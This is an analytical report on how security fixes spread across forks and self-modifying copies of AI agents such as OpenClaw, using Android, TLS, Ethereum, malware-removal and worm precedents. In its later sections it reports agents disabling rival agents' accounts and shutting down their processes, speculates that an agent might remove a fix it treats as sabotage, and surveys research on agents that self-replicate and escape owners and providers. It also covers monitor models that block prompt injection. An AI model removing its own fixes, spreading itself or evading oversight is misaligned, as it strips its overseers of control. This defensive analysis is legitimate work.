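*An Investigation of the Android Kernel Patch Ecosystem* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traced patches through public code and the compiled software of phones. *Deploying Android Security Updates* (Jones, Yen and colleagues, 2020) studied the last two steps, using announcements from US mobile networks and records of phones that visited a social network. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy, 2024) examined flaws in the chip makers' own software. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) followed the fixes for 17 Linux flaws.

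| Part of the chain | Delay | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Linux to Google's monthly kernel branches | Median of 21.5 days | Shehada and Qian |
| Qualcomm's main branch to its chip branches | At least two to three months for about half of fixes | Zhang and colleagues |
| Chip maker's announcement to phone update | Median of 71 days | Klischies and colleagues |
| Google's bulletin to release by phone makers and networks | Median of 24 days | Jones and colleagues |
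| Release to installation | Median of 11 days | Jones and colleagues |
| Linux to updates from several phone makers | 200 days or more for over half of Linux flaws | Zhang and colleagues |
| Linux to updates for Google's Pixel phones | Median of 181 days | Shehada and Qian |

The rows cover different flaws and years, so they can't be meaningfully added together. Some also leave out fixes that never arrived. When Shehada and Qian included fixes that were still missing, the median for Google's kernel branches rose from 21.5 to at least 71.4 days. Their Pixel figure comes from only eight cases, and in nine others the phone was still unpatched. Klischies and colleagues give 52 days instead of 71 in another part of their paper. They also found that about 41 per cent of chip flaws were missing from every phone's list of fixes, although phone makers may have repaired some without listing them.

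CVE-2019-2215 shows how much luck affected which devices got a fix. Linux developers fixed the flaw on 1 February 2018, without a CVE number to mark it as a security problem. Google copied the fix five days later, and one Qualcomm branch received it in March through a routine merge. An older branch for the same chip still lacked it when support ended in January 2020. Samsung's Galaxy S8 got the fix only because Samsung built its Android 9 update from the newer branch. Google did not announce the flaw until October 2019, after a warning from its own security researchers.

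Such warnings are still incomplete. Phone makers rely on Google's monthly security bulletins to decide which fixes to take, but only three of the 17 flaws Shehada and Qian studied had appeared in a bulletin.

### What Treble and Mainline changed

Before Android 8 came out in 2017, phone makers had to adapt every Android update to each phone's chipset. Project Treble put a stable interface between Android and the chip-specific code. Google can change Android, and the chip maker's code should keep working because it still receives requests in the same format.

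Project Mainline, announced in 2019, shortens the update chain further by letting Google update some Android components through its Play Store, much like apps, so phone makers and networks don't have to release those updates.

Jones and colleagues found that security updates took 19 days on average to become available for Treble phones and 26 days for others. They also found that a model's age had little effect on the delay, so the difference is probably not just because Treble phones are newer. The gain was probably small because phone makers and networks still had to test and release each update.

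Upgrades to new Android versions improved more. According to Google figures quoted in XDA Developers' *Google shows just how much Project Treble has improved OS Android adoption*, Android 8 was on 8.9 per cent of devices just before its successor came out, while Android 9 was on 22.6 per cent at the same stage. This is good evidence that upgrading became easier, though Google chose the comparison and it doesn't measure security fixes.

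These studies don't show how much Mainline helped. Jones and colleagues identified updates by a phone's build number, which a Mainline update doesn't change. Only 11 per cent of the active phones in their data supported Mainline, and most of those were Google's own.

A stable interface also doesn't let Google fix a flaw in a chip maker's driver by replacing Android components. Nor does it make anyone install a repaired component. Google now builds a standard core kernel, and phone makers keep their drivers in separate modules. Even so, Shehada and Qian found that the Pixel 10 was still on an unpatched kernel branch in mid-September 2026, three software releases after a suitable repaired branch became available on 1 July.

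### Google's apps as a gate

Anyone can fork Android's open-source code, but a phone maker needs Google's permission to include the Play Store and other Google apps. Google gives permission only if the maker's devices meet a compatibility standard and pass a series of tests. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) explains why this permission matters so much commercially. Many apps also depend on Google's private programming interfaces and don't work properly without them.

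The compatibility tests mainly ensure that apps behave the same way on different phones, but Google can also tie approval to fixes. In 2022, the chip designer Arm repaired five flaws in a graphics driver. Months later, Google's researchers found the flaws in every phone they tested. According to Dark Reading's *'Patch Lag' Leaves Millions of Android Devices Vulnerable*, Google then said that phone makers would have to take the patch to meet future requirements for the *security patch level*, the date that shows which fixes a phone has.

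App makers can set up gates too. Google's Play Integrity service lets an app check whether it is running on a certified phone. On Android 13 and later, the strongest result requires a security update from the past year. That excludes abandoned phones, but a phone 11 months behind can still pass. GrapheneOS, a security-focused fork, can't get the strongest result even with current patches, because Google has not certified it. A gate that checks for approved copies rather than the fix itself can therefore shut out safe forks.

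Amazon could leave Google's system and run its own Android fork, Fire OS, on its tablets because it had its own app store, sold its own devices and didn't need Google's apps to reach customers. Huawei left under pressure after US trade restrictions in 2019 cut it off from Google's apps for new phones. It developed an alternative system, and by 2024 it had released a version that no longer ran Android apps. Developers can't merge a fix to Android's code into such a system. Denying access to a fork that still follows the original code can therefore lead its developers to build a separate program.

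### What EU competition law allows

Google used to require compatibility even on phones without its apps. Phone makers that wanted the Play Store had to sign an *anti-fragmentation agreement* promising not to sell any device with an incompatible Android fork. Six of the largest phone makers refused to develop Fire OS devices with Amazon because they feared breaching these agreements. The lack of the Play Store may also have contributed to the failure of Fire OS on phones.

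The European Commission fined Google in 2018 for this and other practices. On 2 July 2026, the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal and upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion, according to the Court's press release, *Google Android* (2026).

Google's abuse was to apply its compatibility rules to devices that didn't carry its apps. The rules for devices that did carry them were never in dispute. Google argued that it needed to stop Android from splitting into incompatible versions. A lower EU court rejected this in 2022, partly because Google could have reserved the name "Android" for compatible devices, which would have restricted competition less. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not reconsider the argument, because it can rule only on points of law and found that Google was disputing the facts.

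A skill marketplace could probably require a fix on every copy that connects to it. The legal risk would be much greater if a dominant marketplace also made hosting companies promise not to run unapproved forks for any customer. The judgment concerns broad compatibility rules, so a court might be more willing to accept a rule about one urgent security fix. It would also have to decide whether the marketplace was dominant.

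### Old TLS versions and Ethereum upgrades

Browser makers had much less trouble making access depend on an upgrade. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. When a browser connects to a site, it lists the TLS versions it accepts and the site's server picks one. In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that their browsers would stop accepting TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020. Almost no one would then be able to reach sites that supported nothing newer.

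Only about 0.5 per cent of Chrome's encrypted connections still used the old versions at the time of the announcement, so the gate finished a change that most sites had already made. Chrome marked the remaining sites "not secure" before it blocked them. Mozilla switched the old versions off in March 2020 but soon restored them for a few months because some government sites with pandemic information still depended on them.

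A site couldn't get past this gate just by claiming to support TLS 1.2, because its server had to use the protocol correctly. But using a new protocol version doesn't prove that a server is secure. Heartbleed, a severe flaw disclosed in 2014, affected the first releases of the OpenSSL library to support TLS 1.2 but not earlier ones.

Ethereum shows what happens when people excluded by a compatibility requirement can manage without those who meet it. Computers called *nodes* check each new block of transactions against a shared set of rules. To change the rules, developers release new software and set a time for the switch. After that, outdated nodes reject blocks that are valid under the new rules or accept ones that aren't, so they fall off the main chain. Ethereum users call such an upgrade a hard fork, even when nobody starts an independently developed copy.

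In June 2016, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. The developers proposed a rule change to return the money, and most of the network adopted it in July. Some users objected to reversing a transaction and continued with the old rules. They already had the software and a complete copy of the chain's history, so they only needed enough people to keep running it. Their chain, Ethereum Classic, still exists, but it has been easier to attack because fewer computers protected it. In 2019 and 2020, attackers gained enough control over block production to rewrite parts of its recent history.

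Ethereum can exclude unpatched nodes only when a fix changes which blocks a node accepts. A node with an unrepaired memory error can stay on the main chain indefinitely if it handles blocks correctly. Most fixes to agents have the same problem, because a copy without the permission check can still download skills and answer messages in the right format.

### A sandbox as a stable place for fixes

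For agents, the closest equivalent to Treble is a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that controls which files, programs and network addresses the agent can use. Pirch and colleagues say Docker Sandbox can run different agents. A fix to such a sandbox could protect both an OpenClaw fork in TypeScript and a reimplementation in Rust, however often they rewrite themselves, as long as they can't change the sandbox.

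Current agents often fall short of this. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined OpenClaw's code from March 2026 and found that its sandbox was off by default and that a compromised agent could overwrite its own logs. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw, IronClaw, NanoBot and NemoClaw and found that all four controlled file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming messages. An attacker who took over the message processing might therefore get past the file controls too.

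Ge built a prototype with several layers of protection outside the agent: a sandbox, short-lived permissions for each task, a log that the agent could only add to, and a separate language model that checked whether each action matched the user's request. The layers other than the model added only about 18 milliseconds of delay, although the prototype used lighter isolation than Ge recommends for real use.

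The separate model could be a useful place for behavioural fixes, because a maintainer who changed its instructions would affect every agent behind it without editing any of them. In Ge's tests, five such models blocked between 93 and 98.5 per cent of malicious actions caused by hidden instructions or poisoned documents, but did less well with malicious skills. False alarms are also a serious problem. If one action in 100 were malicious, fewer than a quarter of the actions that the best locally run model blocked would be real attacks.

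The interface also has to carry the sender's identity, because a sandbox that receives only a shell command can't determine whether the owner or a stranger sent it. For the permission check to work there, the part of the system that receives messages would have to attach that identity in a way the agent can't forge. Even then, a list of permitted files and addresses can't show whether the owner wanted a particular email sent, so a sandbox can handle only part of an agent's safety.

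### What agent protocols reveal about versions

Agents already exchange version numbers. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Under MCP's November 2025 specification, the connecting program sends a protocol version, which is a date. The server replies with that version or another it supports, and the program should disconnect if it can't use the server's choice. Each side also sends its software's name and version.

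Google introduced the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in 2025 so that agents could work together. An agent publishes an *agent card*, a file that lists its skills, its own version, the protocol versions it uses and how to log in. Since version 0.3 of A2A, the card's publisher can sign it so that readers can check that nobody has altered it.

Neither specification has a standard field for listing a copy's safety fixes. The security entries on an agent card describe how to log in. A copy of OpenClaw could support the newest MCP version and still run commands from strangers. Both protocols allow extensions, so developers could add a list of fixes, but they would have to limit who could read it. Otherwise attackers could use it to find outdated copies, as they could with the version number OpenClaw used to display.

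A self-reported version is weak evidence that an agent has the fix. An owner who ports a fix by hand may keep the old version number, and a gate would wrongly refuse that copy. A fork can also take the new version number in a merge but lose the fix in a conflict. In 2018, the researchers Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell checked Android phones' software for individual patches and found that some phones lacked fixes implied by their stated patch level.

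### Gates at registries, model providers and websites

A skill registry is a natural place to require a fix because many separately written agents use it. If ClawHub required a particular fix, the rule could affect NanoBot's users as well as OpenClaw's. Its operators could also release new skills only for a repaired version of the sandbox interface, so owners who wanted the skills would have to update. But many users already have copies of ClawHub's public archive, and a fork could get skills from those instead. Ge also points out that OpenClaw does not check whether skills stay within the permissions their authors declare.

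Model providers control access to their hosted models, which owners can't copy. Besides changing the model itself, a provider could refuse requests from outdated harnesses if it could recognise them. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked outside harnesses that had been imitating its own coding tool, Claude Code, to use cheaper subscriptions. This shows that a provider can enforce such a rule to some extent, but that developers will disguise a harness if they have enough to gain. Owners could also avoid the rule by changing providers or running a local model.

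Websites have the least information. Some operators now sign their agents' web requests, which lets a site confirm who operates an agent but not which fixes it has. An agent that controls an ordinary browser can also look much like a human visitor, so a strict access rule would mainly affect agents that identify themselves honestly.

The browser makers succeeded because they acted together and site owners had no other way to reach most visitors. A gate for agents would be strongest if the main model providers and registries adopted the same rule. Competitors would need to take care in how they agreed on the rule, because a joint refusal to serve customers can break competition law.

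### What remote attestation proves

*Remote attestation* lets a computer prove which software it loaded, without the other side having to trust what that software reports. It usually relies on a security chip with a private key that ordinary programs can't read:

1. As the computer starts, it computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if the file changes, for each program it loads. The chip combines these hashes in a register.
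2. The gate sends a random number, so that the computer can't reuse an old answer.
3. The chip signs the register's value and the random number with its private key.
4. The gate checks the signature and compares the value with a list of approved ones.

The register changes with each program according to

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(program))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the chip joins the two values before hashing them. Changing a single character in any program gives a different final value. The gate can therefore confirm that the computer loaded an approved version, assuming the chip and the software that takes the measurements are sound. It does not learn whether that version has other flaws, or what an attacker has done to the program in memory since it started.

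Checking measured values against a list works poorly for an agent that edits its own code, because every edit produces a value that isn't on the list. If each of NanoClaw's roughly 12,600 GitHub forks ran an agent that changed its code once a day, the gate could receive that many unfamiliar values daily. Someone would have to review each change, or the gate would have to refuse nearly every customised copy. Leaving the agent's code out of the measurement avoids this problem, but then the measurement can't verify a fix in that code. Memories and instruction files can also weaken a fix without changing any program.

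A better approach is to attest only the sandbox, which the agent can't edit. The gate could then verify that the repaired sandbox had started, while the agent inside could keep changing. An owner could still use an approved machine to download skills and pass them to an unprotected copy of the agent. This approach also requires suitable hardware, and owners may object to giving marketplaces a say in what their computers run.

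### When a gate drives forks away

Suppose a fix would reach a share *q* of copies without a gate. With a gate, a share *a* install the fix to keep their access, and the rest leave for services without the rule, where a share *d* of them still get the fix. Reach with the gate is then

a + (1 − a) × d

With invented figures of *q* = 50 per cent and *d* = 10 per cent, a gate that persuades 80 per cent of owners raises reach to 82 per cent. If it persuades only 40 per cent, reach falls to 46 per cent, which is worse than having no gate. The gate breaks even when it persuades about 44 per cent of owners.

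Even in the successful case, only a tenth of the copies that leave get the fix, instead of half. Maintainers who no longer use OpenClaw's marketplace also have less reason to keep their code compatible with it, so they may stop merging upstream changes altogether. A tracking fork would then become a hard fork, and later fixes would need porting.

To keep more forks from leaving, the operators could announce the rule months ahead for routine fixes, as the browser makers did, and first provide a stable interface so that complying takes little work. They could accept any fork that passes an attack test, rather than only official versions, although a fork's developers might write code that recognises the test. They could also block only the risky service. For example, a copy without the permission check could lose access to skills that run shell commands but still download a weather skill and,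 most importantly, the fix.

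## Copies that nobody maintains

Losing access to a marketplace persuades an owner to install a fix only if the owner notices the loss. Some forks have no maintainer to port fixes, and some installed copies run on servers their owners have forgotten. An agent could in principle also keep running with no owner.

Nobody has counted any of these for the OpenClaw family. GitHub's fork totals are little help because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, they include many mirrors and temporary copies made to propose a change.

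### An abandoned fork with five million downloads

A flaw in a family of Rust libraries shows what happens when the most popular fork has no active maintainer. The libraries unpack tar archives, which bundle many files into one. The original library was async-tar. Tokio-tar is a fork of it, krata-tokio-tar is a fork of tokio-tar, and astral-tokio-tar is a fork of krata-tokio-tar. In August 2025, the security company Edera found the same flaw in all four and named it TARmageddon (CVE-2025-62518).

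Edera's *TARmageddon (CVE-2025-62518)* explains that an archive can state a file's size in two places. If one gave the true size and the other gave zero, the libraries used the zero and read the file's contents as further archive entries instead of skipping them. An attacker could hide a second archive inside the first this way. A security scanner would approve the visible files, and the library would then unpack the hidden ones too, perhaps replacing a configuration file with one that runs the attacker's code. Edera's Alex Zenla told CyberScoop that the flaw was easy to exploit.

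Edera had patches within a day, but tokio-tar, with over 5 million downloads, appeared to be abandoned. Neither tokio-tar nor async-tar listed a security contact, so Edera had to track down their maintainers while keeping the flaw secret for 60 days. When Edera published the details on 21 October, the active forks had the fix but tokio-tar did not. Edera's timeline records a response from tokio-tar on 22 August, so somebody apparently received the patch but never released it.

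RustSec (2025), a database of security advisories for Rust, recommended that tokio-tar's users switch to another library, such as astral-tokio-tar. Updating tokio-tar doesn't help, because its newest version still has the flaw. To get the fix, a developer has to name a different library in the program's list of dependencies, test the program and release it again, which takes more work than updating. Edera warned several projects that used the faulty code. One planned to switch or drop the library, another didn't use the dangerous function, and the rest did not reply.

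Even the maintained fork didn't protect all its users. Debian's *CVE-2025-62518* lists the astral-tokio-tar package as still vulnerable in one release of Debian, a version of Linux. Debian's developers had classed the problem in that release as minor, and newer releases have the fix.

Edera also retired its own fork, krata-tokio-tar, so that users would move to one maintained version. Maintainers who give up an OpenClaw fork could likewise publish a final release that points owners to a maintained version. Owners would also have to move their agent's memories, skills and instructions, some of which could carry over the old unsafe behaviour.

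### Warning the owners

If the software gives no warning, someone else can contact the owner. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) describes an early large experiment with this approach. About three weeks after the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL became public, the researchers began emailing the network contacts of vulnerable servers. They emailed a random half first and the rest just over a week later, so the second half served as a control group in the meantime.

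Later trials produced very different results. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock et al., 2016) covered more than 44,000 vulnerable websites, but only 5.8 per cent of its 35,832 reports reached anyone. About 40 per cent of the owners who read a report fixed the problem, or roughly two repaired sites for every 100 reports sent. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li et al., 2016) found that detailed messages sent directly to network contacts worked best, but most recipients did nothing and reminders didn't help.

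*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass et al., 2021) reports more success with website owners whose privacy settings could get them into legal trouble. Of the owners who were sent a letter about compliance by a legal research group, 76.3 per cent fixed the setting, compared with 33.9 per cent of those who were sent an email about privacy by computer scientists.

Çetin and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, worked with an internet provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai, a program that takes over cameras, routers and similar equipment. The provider emailed some of these customers and put others in a *walled garden*, which blocks nearly all internet access and shows a page explaining how to remove the infection.

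| Trial | Message | Fixed with it | Fixed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues | Email to network contacts | 39.5% | 26.8% |
| Maass and colleagues | Letter or email to website owners | 56.6% | 9.2% |
| Çetin and colleagues | Walled garden | 92% | 58–74% |

The range in the last row covers the control group and two other networks whose customers got no message. Email alone made no observable difference in that trial.

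The problems differed too much to rank the methods fairly. Changing a privacy setting is easy, and restarting a device clears Mirai from its memory, which probably explains why so many unwarned customers got rid of it. Restarting an outdated agent doesn't fix it. Still, the results suggest that a warning works much better when the owner can't miss it and has something to lose by ignoring it.

Warnings would often fail to reach the owners of OpenClaw agents, because an exposed control page doesn't give the owner's address. An agent that handles its owner's mail might read the warning first, but a well-protected agent should ignore a stranger's message telling it to change its own software.

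### Blocking by network and hosting providers

A hosting company can reach customers whom researchers can't, and Hunt.io's sample suggested that nearly all the exposed OpenClaw copies were on rented servers. The company could email the account holder, then block outside access to the agent's control page, and suspend the server only if nobody responded. Blocking access is easy to reverse and doesn't touch the owner's files, but it leaves some flaws open, because the agent can still read a malicious web page or email.

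Forgotten agents on rented servers may also stop by themselves. When the owner's card expires, the hosting company or the model provider eventually cuts off service. A copy that runs a local model on a home computer has no hosting or model fees, so it could run for much longer.

A compromised machine still needs repair after its operator loses contact with it. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) describes the end of Sality, a network of more than 11 million infected devices that passed instructions to one another instead of relying on a central server. In August 2026, CrowdStrike and its partners manipulated the lists that the infected machines used to find each other, which permanently cut off the operator. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, still had to work with internet providers to find the infected devices and help clean them.

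### Removing malware under a court order

US authorities have also deleted malware from computers without asking the owners first. The best-documented example is PlugX, a program hackers used to control Windows computers and steal files. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. French authorities and the security company Sekoia had taken control of the address that one version contacted for commands, and the FBI used this access to send the delete command to infected computers in the United States. By January 2025, it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. The FBI tested the command beforehand to check that it didn't affect the computers' legitimate functions, and notified owners through their internet providers.

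The legal basis was a series of nine warrants under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Since 2016, the rule has let one judge authorise remote access to computers in five or more judicial districts if the investigation concerns illegal damage to computers and someone has damaged those machines without authorisation.

The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes a more recent court-approved removal of malware from over 100 servers. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, so most of the benefit came from stopping its further spread.

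Rule 41 would be a poor fit for an outdated agent. A copy of OpenClaw that merely lacks a permission check is vulnerable, but nobody has damaged it yet. Even after a break-in, the authorities have usually only removed the intruder's software. In 2021, the FBI deleted hundreds of back doors that hackers had left in Microsoft Exchange email servers, but it did not patch the flaw that let them in.

The closest precedent for a forced fix is from early 2024, when the FBI removed malware from hundreds of home and office routers and changed their firewall rules to block the hackers' access. The FBI had tested the change on the relevant type of router, and owners could undo it with a factory reset.

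### Why changing an agent is riskier

Known malware is much the same on every computer, and hardly any owner wants to keep it. Investigators can test a removal command once and expect it to work similarly elsewhere. But an agent edited by both its owner and itself may be unlike any other copy.

Suppose a court allowed someone to add the permission check to every exposed OpenClaw agent. One owner might share the agent with a partner, who would lose access. Another might have the agent open greenhouse windows when a sensor sends it a message, and the check would block those messages. The person installing the fix couldn't discover these uses without reading private files. Deleting the agent would be technically simpler but could destroy memories and stop work that people rely on.

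An agent that finds its code unexpectedly changed might also treat the fix as sabotage and remove it. SecurityWeek reports an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of a Claude model worked on the same software without initially knowing about each other. Every model tested concluded that the other agents were deliberately blocking its work, and the agents disabled each other's accounts and shut down rival processes. The experiment didn't test how agents respond to repairs, so the comparison is loose.

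### Patches that spread themselves

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Because worms can reach machines that no maintainer knows about, some people have tried to use them to deliver fixes.

In August 2003, the Welchia worm entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the Blaster worm. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. It also scanned for new machines so heavily that it overloaded networks and disrupted services including Air Canada's check-in. Hajime, a worm that researchers discovered in 2016, closed some of the entry points that the Mirai malware used on household devices. It ran only in memory, so restarting a device removed its protection.

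Both worms entered computers without permission, which is generally illegal whatever the purpose. A worm's author also can't test it on every machine it will reach, and can't easily recall it. A self-spreading patch for customised agents would carry the risks of both an untested change and a hijacked update channel, and blocking access would probably be safer in every case.

### The argument about self-replicating agents

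An agent that copies itself could produce a population without owners. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenClaw-like agents could do this long before AI models can steal and run their own parameters. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another take up about 50 kilobytes, whereas a large model can take up a terabyte. Anyone can download the rest of OpenClaw.

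In the essay's harmless example, an owner asks an agent to copy itself to a rented server. The agent rents the server with the owner's account, installs OpenClaw, copies its files over and starts the new copy. It doesn't need to copy a model, because both agents call a hosted one.

The argument has three more steps. First, a copy might end up outside anyone's control because its owner stops monitoring it or someone releases it on purpose. Second, it could keep getting servers and model access through free services, online work or scams. Third, copies would differ because agents edit their own files, and those better at surviving would become more common, even without a deliberate plan to spread.

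According to the essay, hosting companies can stop such agents by shutting down their servers, model providers by refusing their requests, financial services by cutting off their money, and defenders by exploiting flaws in the harness. Each method has gaps, particularly if the agents can move to other hosts or use open-weight models. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and does not present it as a likely threat to humanity's survival.

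### Objections in the comments

Several commenters questioned whether current agents would or could do this. One OpenClaw user found the agent very passive because it asked for permission before almost everything. The user thought hosted models were too expensive and too unwilling to misbehave, but expected the risk to become serious within six to nine months, once open-weight models had caught up. Another commenter pointed out that websites' checks for automated visitors still stopped most agents, and that failed attempts would give defenders time to learn. A third argued that cryptocurrency payments leave a public trail. The essay's author put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20 per cent, excluding scams that people started themselves.

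Some commenters thought that clumsy early replicators might be useful as a warning. Someone replied that deliberately leaving defences weak would make the warning less convincing. Other commenters proposed defensive agents that would act like an immune system. The author answered that agents with a useful job would tend to lose out to agents that only had to survive and spread, and that the defenders might change in harmful ways. This is also a good objection to helpful worms.

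### What has been observed

In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks related to replication. They found no credible threat at the time, though the models could do many of the steps involved and were improving rapidly. Agents have since completed the whole process in laboratories. In Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, agents broke into test machines and set up working copies of themselves, including copies of an open-weight model. The best model succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts.

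*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) tested whether models could copy themselves onto cheap household devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, spread to all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models completed only individual steps of the process, but Zhou and Freeman expected them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent.

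Nolan also quotes Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, who objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. The objection is fair, because the experiment shows only that a model can do the work under favourable conditions. It doesn't show that agents would start spreading by themselves or get past ordinary defences. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic advises making systems harder to enter and preparing for replicators that are "here to stay".

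There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) reported in October that AI agents had already broken into outside systems and out of their own restricted environments, but that a full escape was still hypothetical. Later that month, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a malicious agent that was recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Someone usually collects the money from such an operation, so this is weak evidence of an agent without an owner. A lasting population of ownerless agents that evolves by selection remains conjecture.

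If one did appear, defenders wouldn't have to find every copy at once. When the number of copies doubles every *T* days, it falls as long as defenders remove more than

1 − 2^(−1/*T*)

of them each day. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. With *T* = 3, defenders would have to remove more than 21 per cent a day. At 30 per cent a day, 1,000 copies would dwindle to fewer than one, on average, in about 55 days.

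This calculation assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. A commenter on the essay compared partial removal to an unfinished course of antibiotics, which can leave the most resistant bacteria to multiply. The commenter concluded that defenders shouldn't use a measure unless they are reasonably sure it will remove every replicator it targets. That seems too strict, because removing most copies still prevents harm and leaves fewer that can change. The comparison is a better argument for acting early, while there are few variants, and for coordinating action among hosting companies, model providers and payment services.

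## Estimating what share of a mixed population a fix reaches

Forks differ too much for one set of rates to describe them all, but a rough estimate of reach is possible if each kind of copy gets its own calculation. Reach is then the sum over all the groups:

Reach = Σ (*w* × *n* × *c* × *u* × *s*)

Here *w* is the group's share of all affected copies. The other letters stand for the same four steps as before: *n* for taking the fix, *c* for making it work in the group's code, *u* for installing it and *s* for keeping it.

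### 1,000 copies after 90 days

Suppose 1,000 copies of OpenClaw and its forks have the same flaw, and OpenClaw's developers released a fix 90 days ago. Every input in this table is an assumption, including the group sizes.

| Group | Copies | *n* | *c* | *u* | *s* | Copies with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified OpenClaw | 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 375 |
| Tracking forks | 250 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1 | 116 |
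| Hard forks | 150 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 19 |
| Self-modifying copies | 100 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 6 |

About 517 copies have a working fix, so reach is 52 per cent. The row for tracking forks shows how small losses build up. Of the 250 copies in that row, 175 belong to forks whose maintainers take the fix. The fix works in 166 of those, and owners install it on 116 of the 166.

The average is a poor guide to the self-modifying copies, of which only 6 in 100 have the fix. Perfecting a single step would raise that number to at most 21, and only if the step were getting every maintainer to take the fix. If a model provider can repair the flaw, a change to the hosted model would reach 36 of the 100 under the earlier illustrative figures, however much the copies had rewritten their own code.

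The table leaves out reimplementations. One that repeated OpenClaw's mistake would probably do no better than a hard fork.

### What compulsory updates and gates add

Suppose compulsory updates raise installation among unmodified copies from 75 to 95 per cent, and a gate raises *n* to 0.9 for both tracking and hard forks. The table shows the effect on the original population and on a second one with far more customised copies. The second population has 200 unmodified copies, 200 from tracking forks, 200 from hard forks and 400 self-modifying copies.

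| Remedy | Original population | More customised population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 29% |
| Compulsory updates | 62% | 33% |
| Gate | 59% | 37% |
| Both | 69% | 41% |

Compulsory updates do slightly better than the gate in the original population, where half of the copies are unmodified. In the other population, the gate adds about twice as much as compulsory updates do. The best remedy therefore depends on the mix of copies, which nobody has measured for OpenClaw.

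Neither remedy helps the self-modifying copies in this calculation, because they can escape both the updater and the gate.

The figure for the gate is also optimistic because it assumes that few forks leave for services without the rule. The gate raises reach only if *n* stays above 59 per cent across the two fork groups. If enough forks left to lower *n* to 50 per cent in both groups, reach would drop from 52 to just under 50 per cent.

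Protecting a fix from self-modification becomes worthwhile once the fix can reach the self-modifying copies. In the original population, so few of these copies received the fix that even if every recipient kept it, fewer than three more copies would be repaired. If *n*, *c* and *u* were all 0.9 for this group, however, 26 of the 100 copies would still have the fix after 50 edits without outside checks, according to the earlier persistence model. Checking after every tenth edit would raise that to about 66.

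### A low and a high case

Measurements from other software give a rough range for most of the inputs. Yi and colleagues' results give an adoption curve for hard forks. Adoption among the Ethereum forks has a ceiling of 76 per cent and takes about 100 days to reach half of that, which gives 35 per cent at day 90. Among the Bitcoin forks, the ceiling is 53 per cent and reaching half of it takes roughly 200 days, which gives about 14 per cent at day 90.

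| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who install an available fix (*u*) | 34% | 97% | Log4j's five-month half-life; Chrome after 21 days |
| Tracking forks with a working fix (*n* × *c*) | 50% | 90% | Assumed |
| Hard forks and self-modifying copies with a working fix (*n* × *c*) | 14% | 35% | Bitcoin and Ethereum forks |
| Self-modifying copies that keep it (*s*) | 22% | 92% | *Masked Erosion*'s acceptance rates, assuming 50 edits |
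| **Reach in the original population** | **22%** | **79%** | Calculated |

The installation rate, *u*, accounts for most of this range. Raising *u* alone from 34 to 97 per cent would lift the low case from 22 to 63 per cent. Both cases apply one installation rate to every group, which overstates the rate for forks, because their owners get the fix later and have less time to install it.

The high case still leaves about 69 of the 100 self-modifying copies without the fix. In the low case, 99 lack it.

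Reach could be lower still. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked publicly reachable servers that used Ollama, a program for running models locally. At most 2.9 per cent of addresses with outdated versions upgraded in place. If all owners in the original population upgraded at that rate, reach would be about 2 per cent. That is probably too low, because people who leave a server open to the internet for months are likely to be among the least attentive owners.

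As with the OpenClaw scans, a falling share of outdated copies is weak evidence of patching. The share of outdated Ollama servers fell after a flaw became public, but mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones replaced them. In the population of 1,000, if 200 unpatched copies went offline, the share with the fix would rise from 52 to 65 per cent without anyone installing it. The risk would also fall, but it would rise again if the owners switched those copies back on.

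### Why the same copies keep missing fixes

When one step is neglected, the next often is too. For example, a company that has stopped merging upstream changes has probably also stopped releasing updates. Each skipped merge makes the next fix harder to port.

Multiplying average rates hides this pattern. Across the original population, the averages are 0.75 for *n*, 0.90 for *c*, 0.69 for *u* and 0.97 for *s*. Their product is 45 per cent, but the actual total is 52 per cent. The unmodified copies do well and the self-modifying copies do badly at every step, so the losses fall repeatedly on the same copies. Calculating each group separately corrects for such differences between groups, but not for those within a group.

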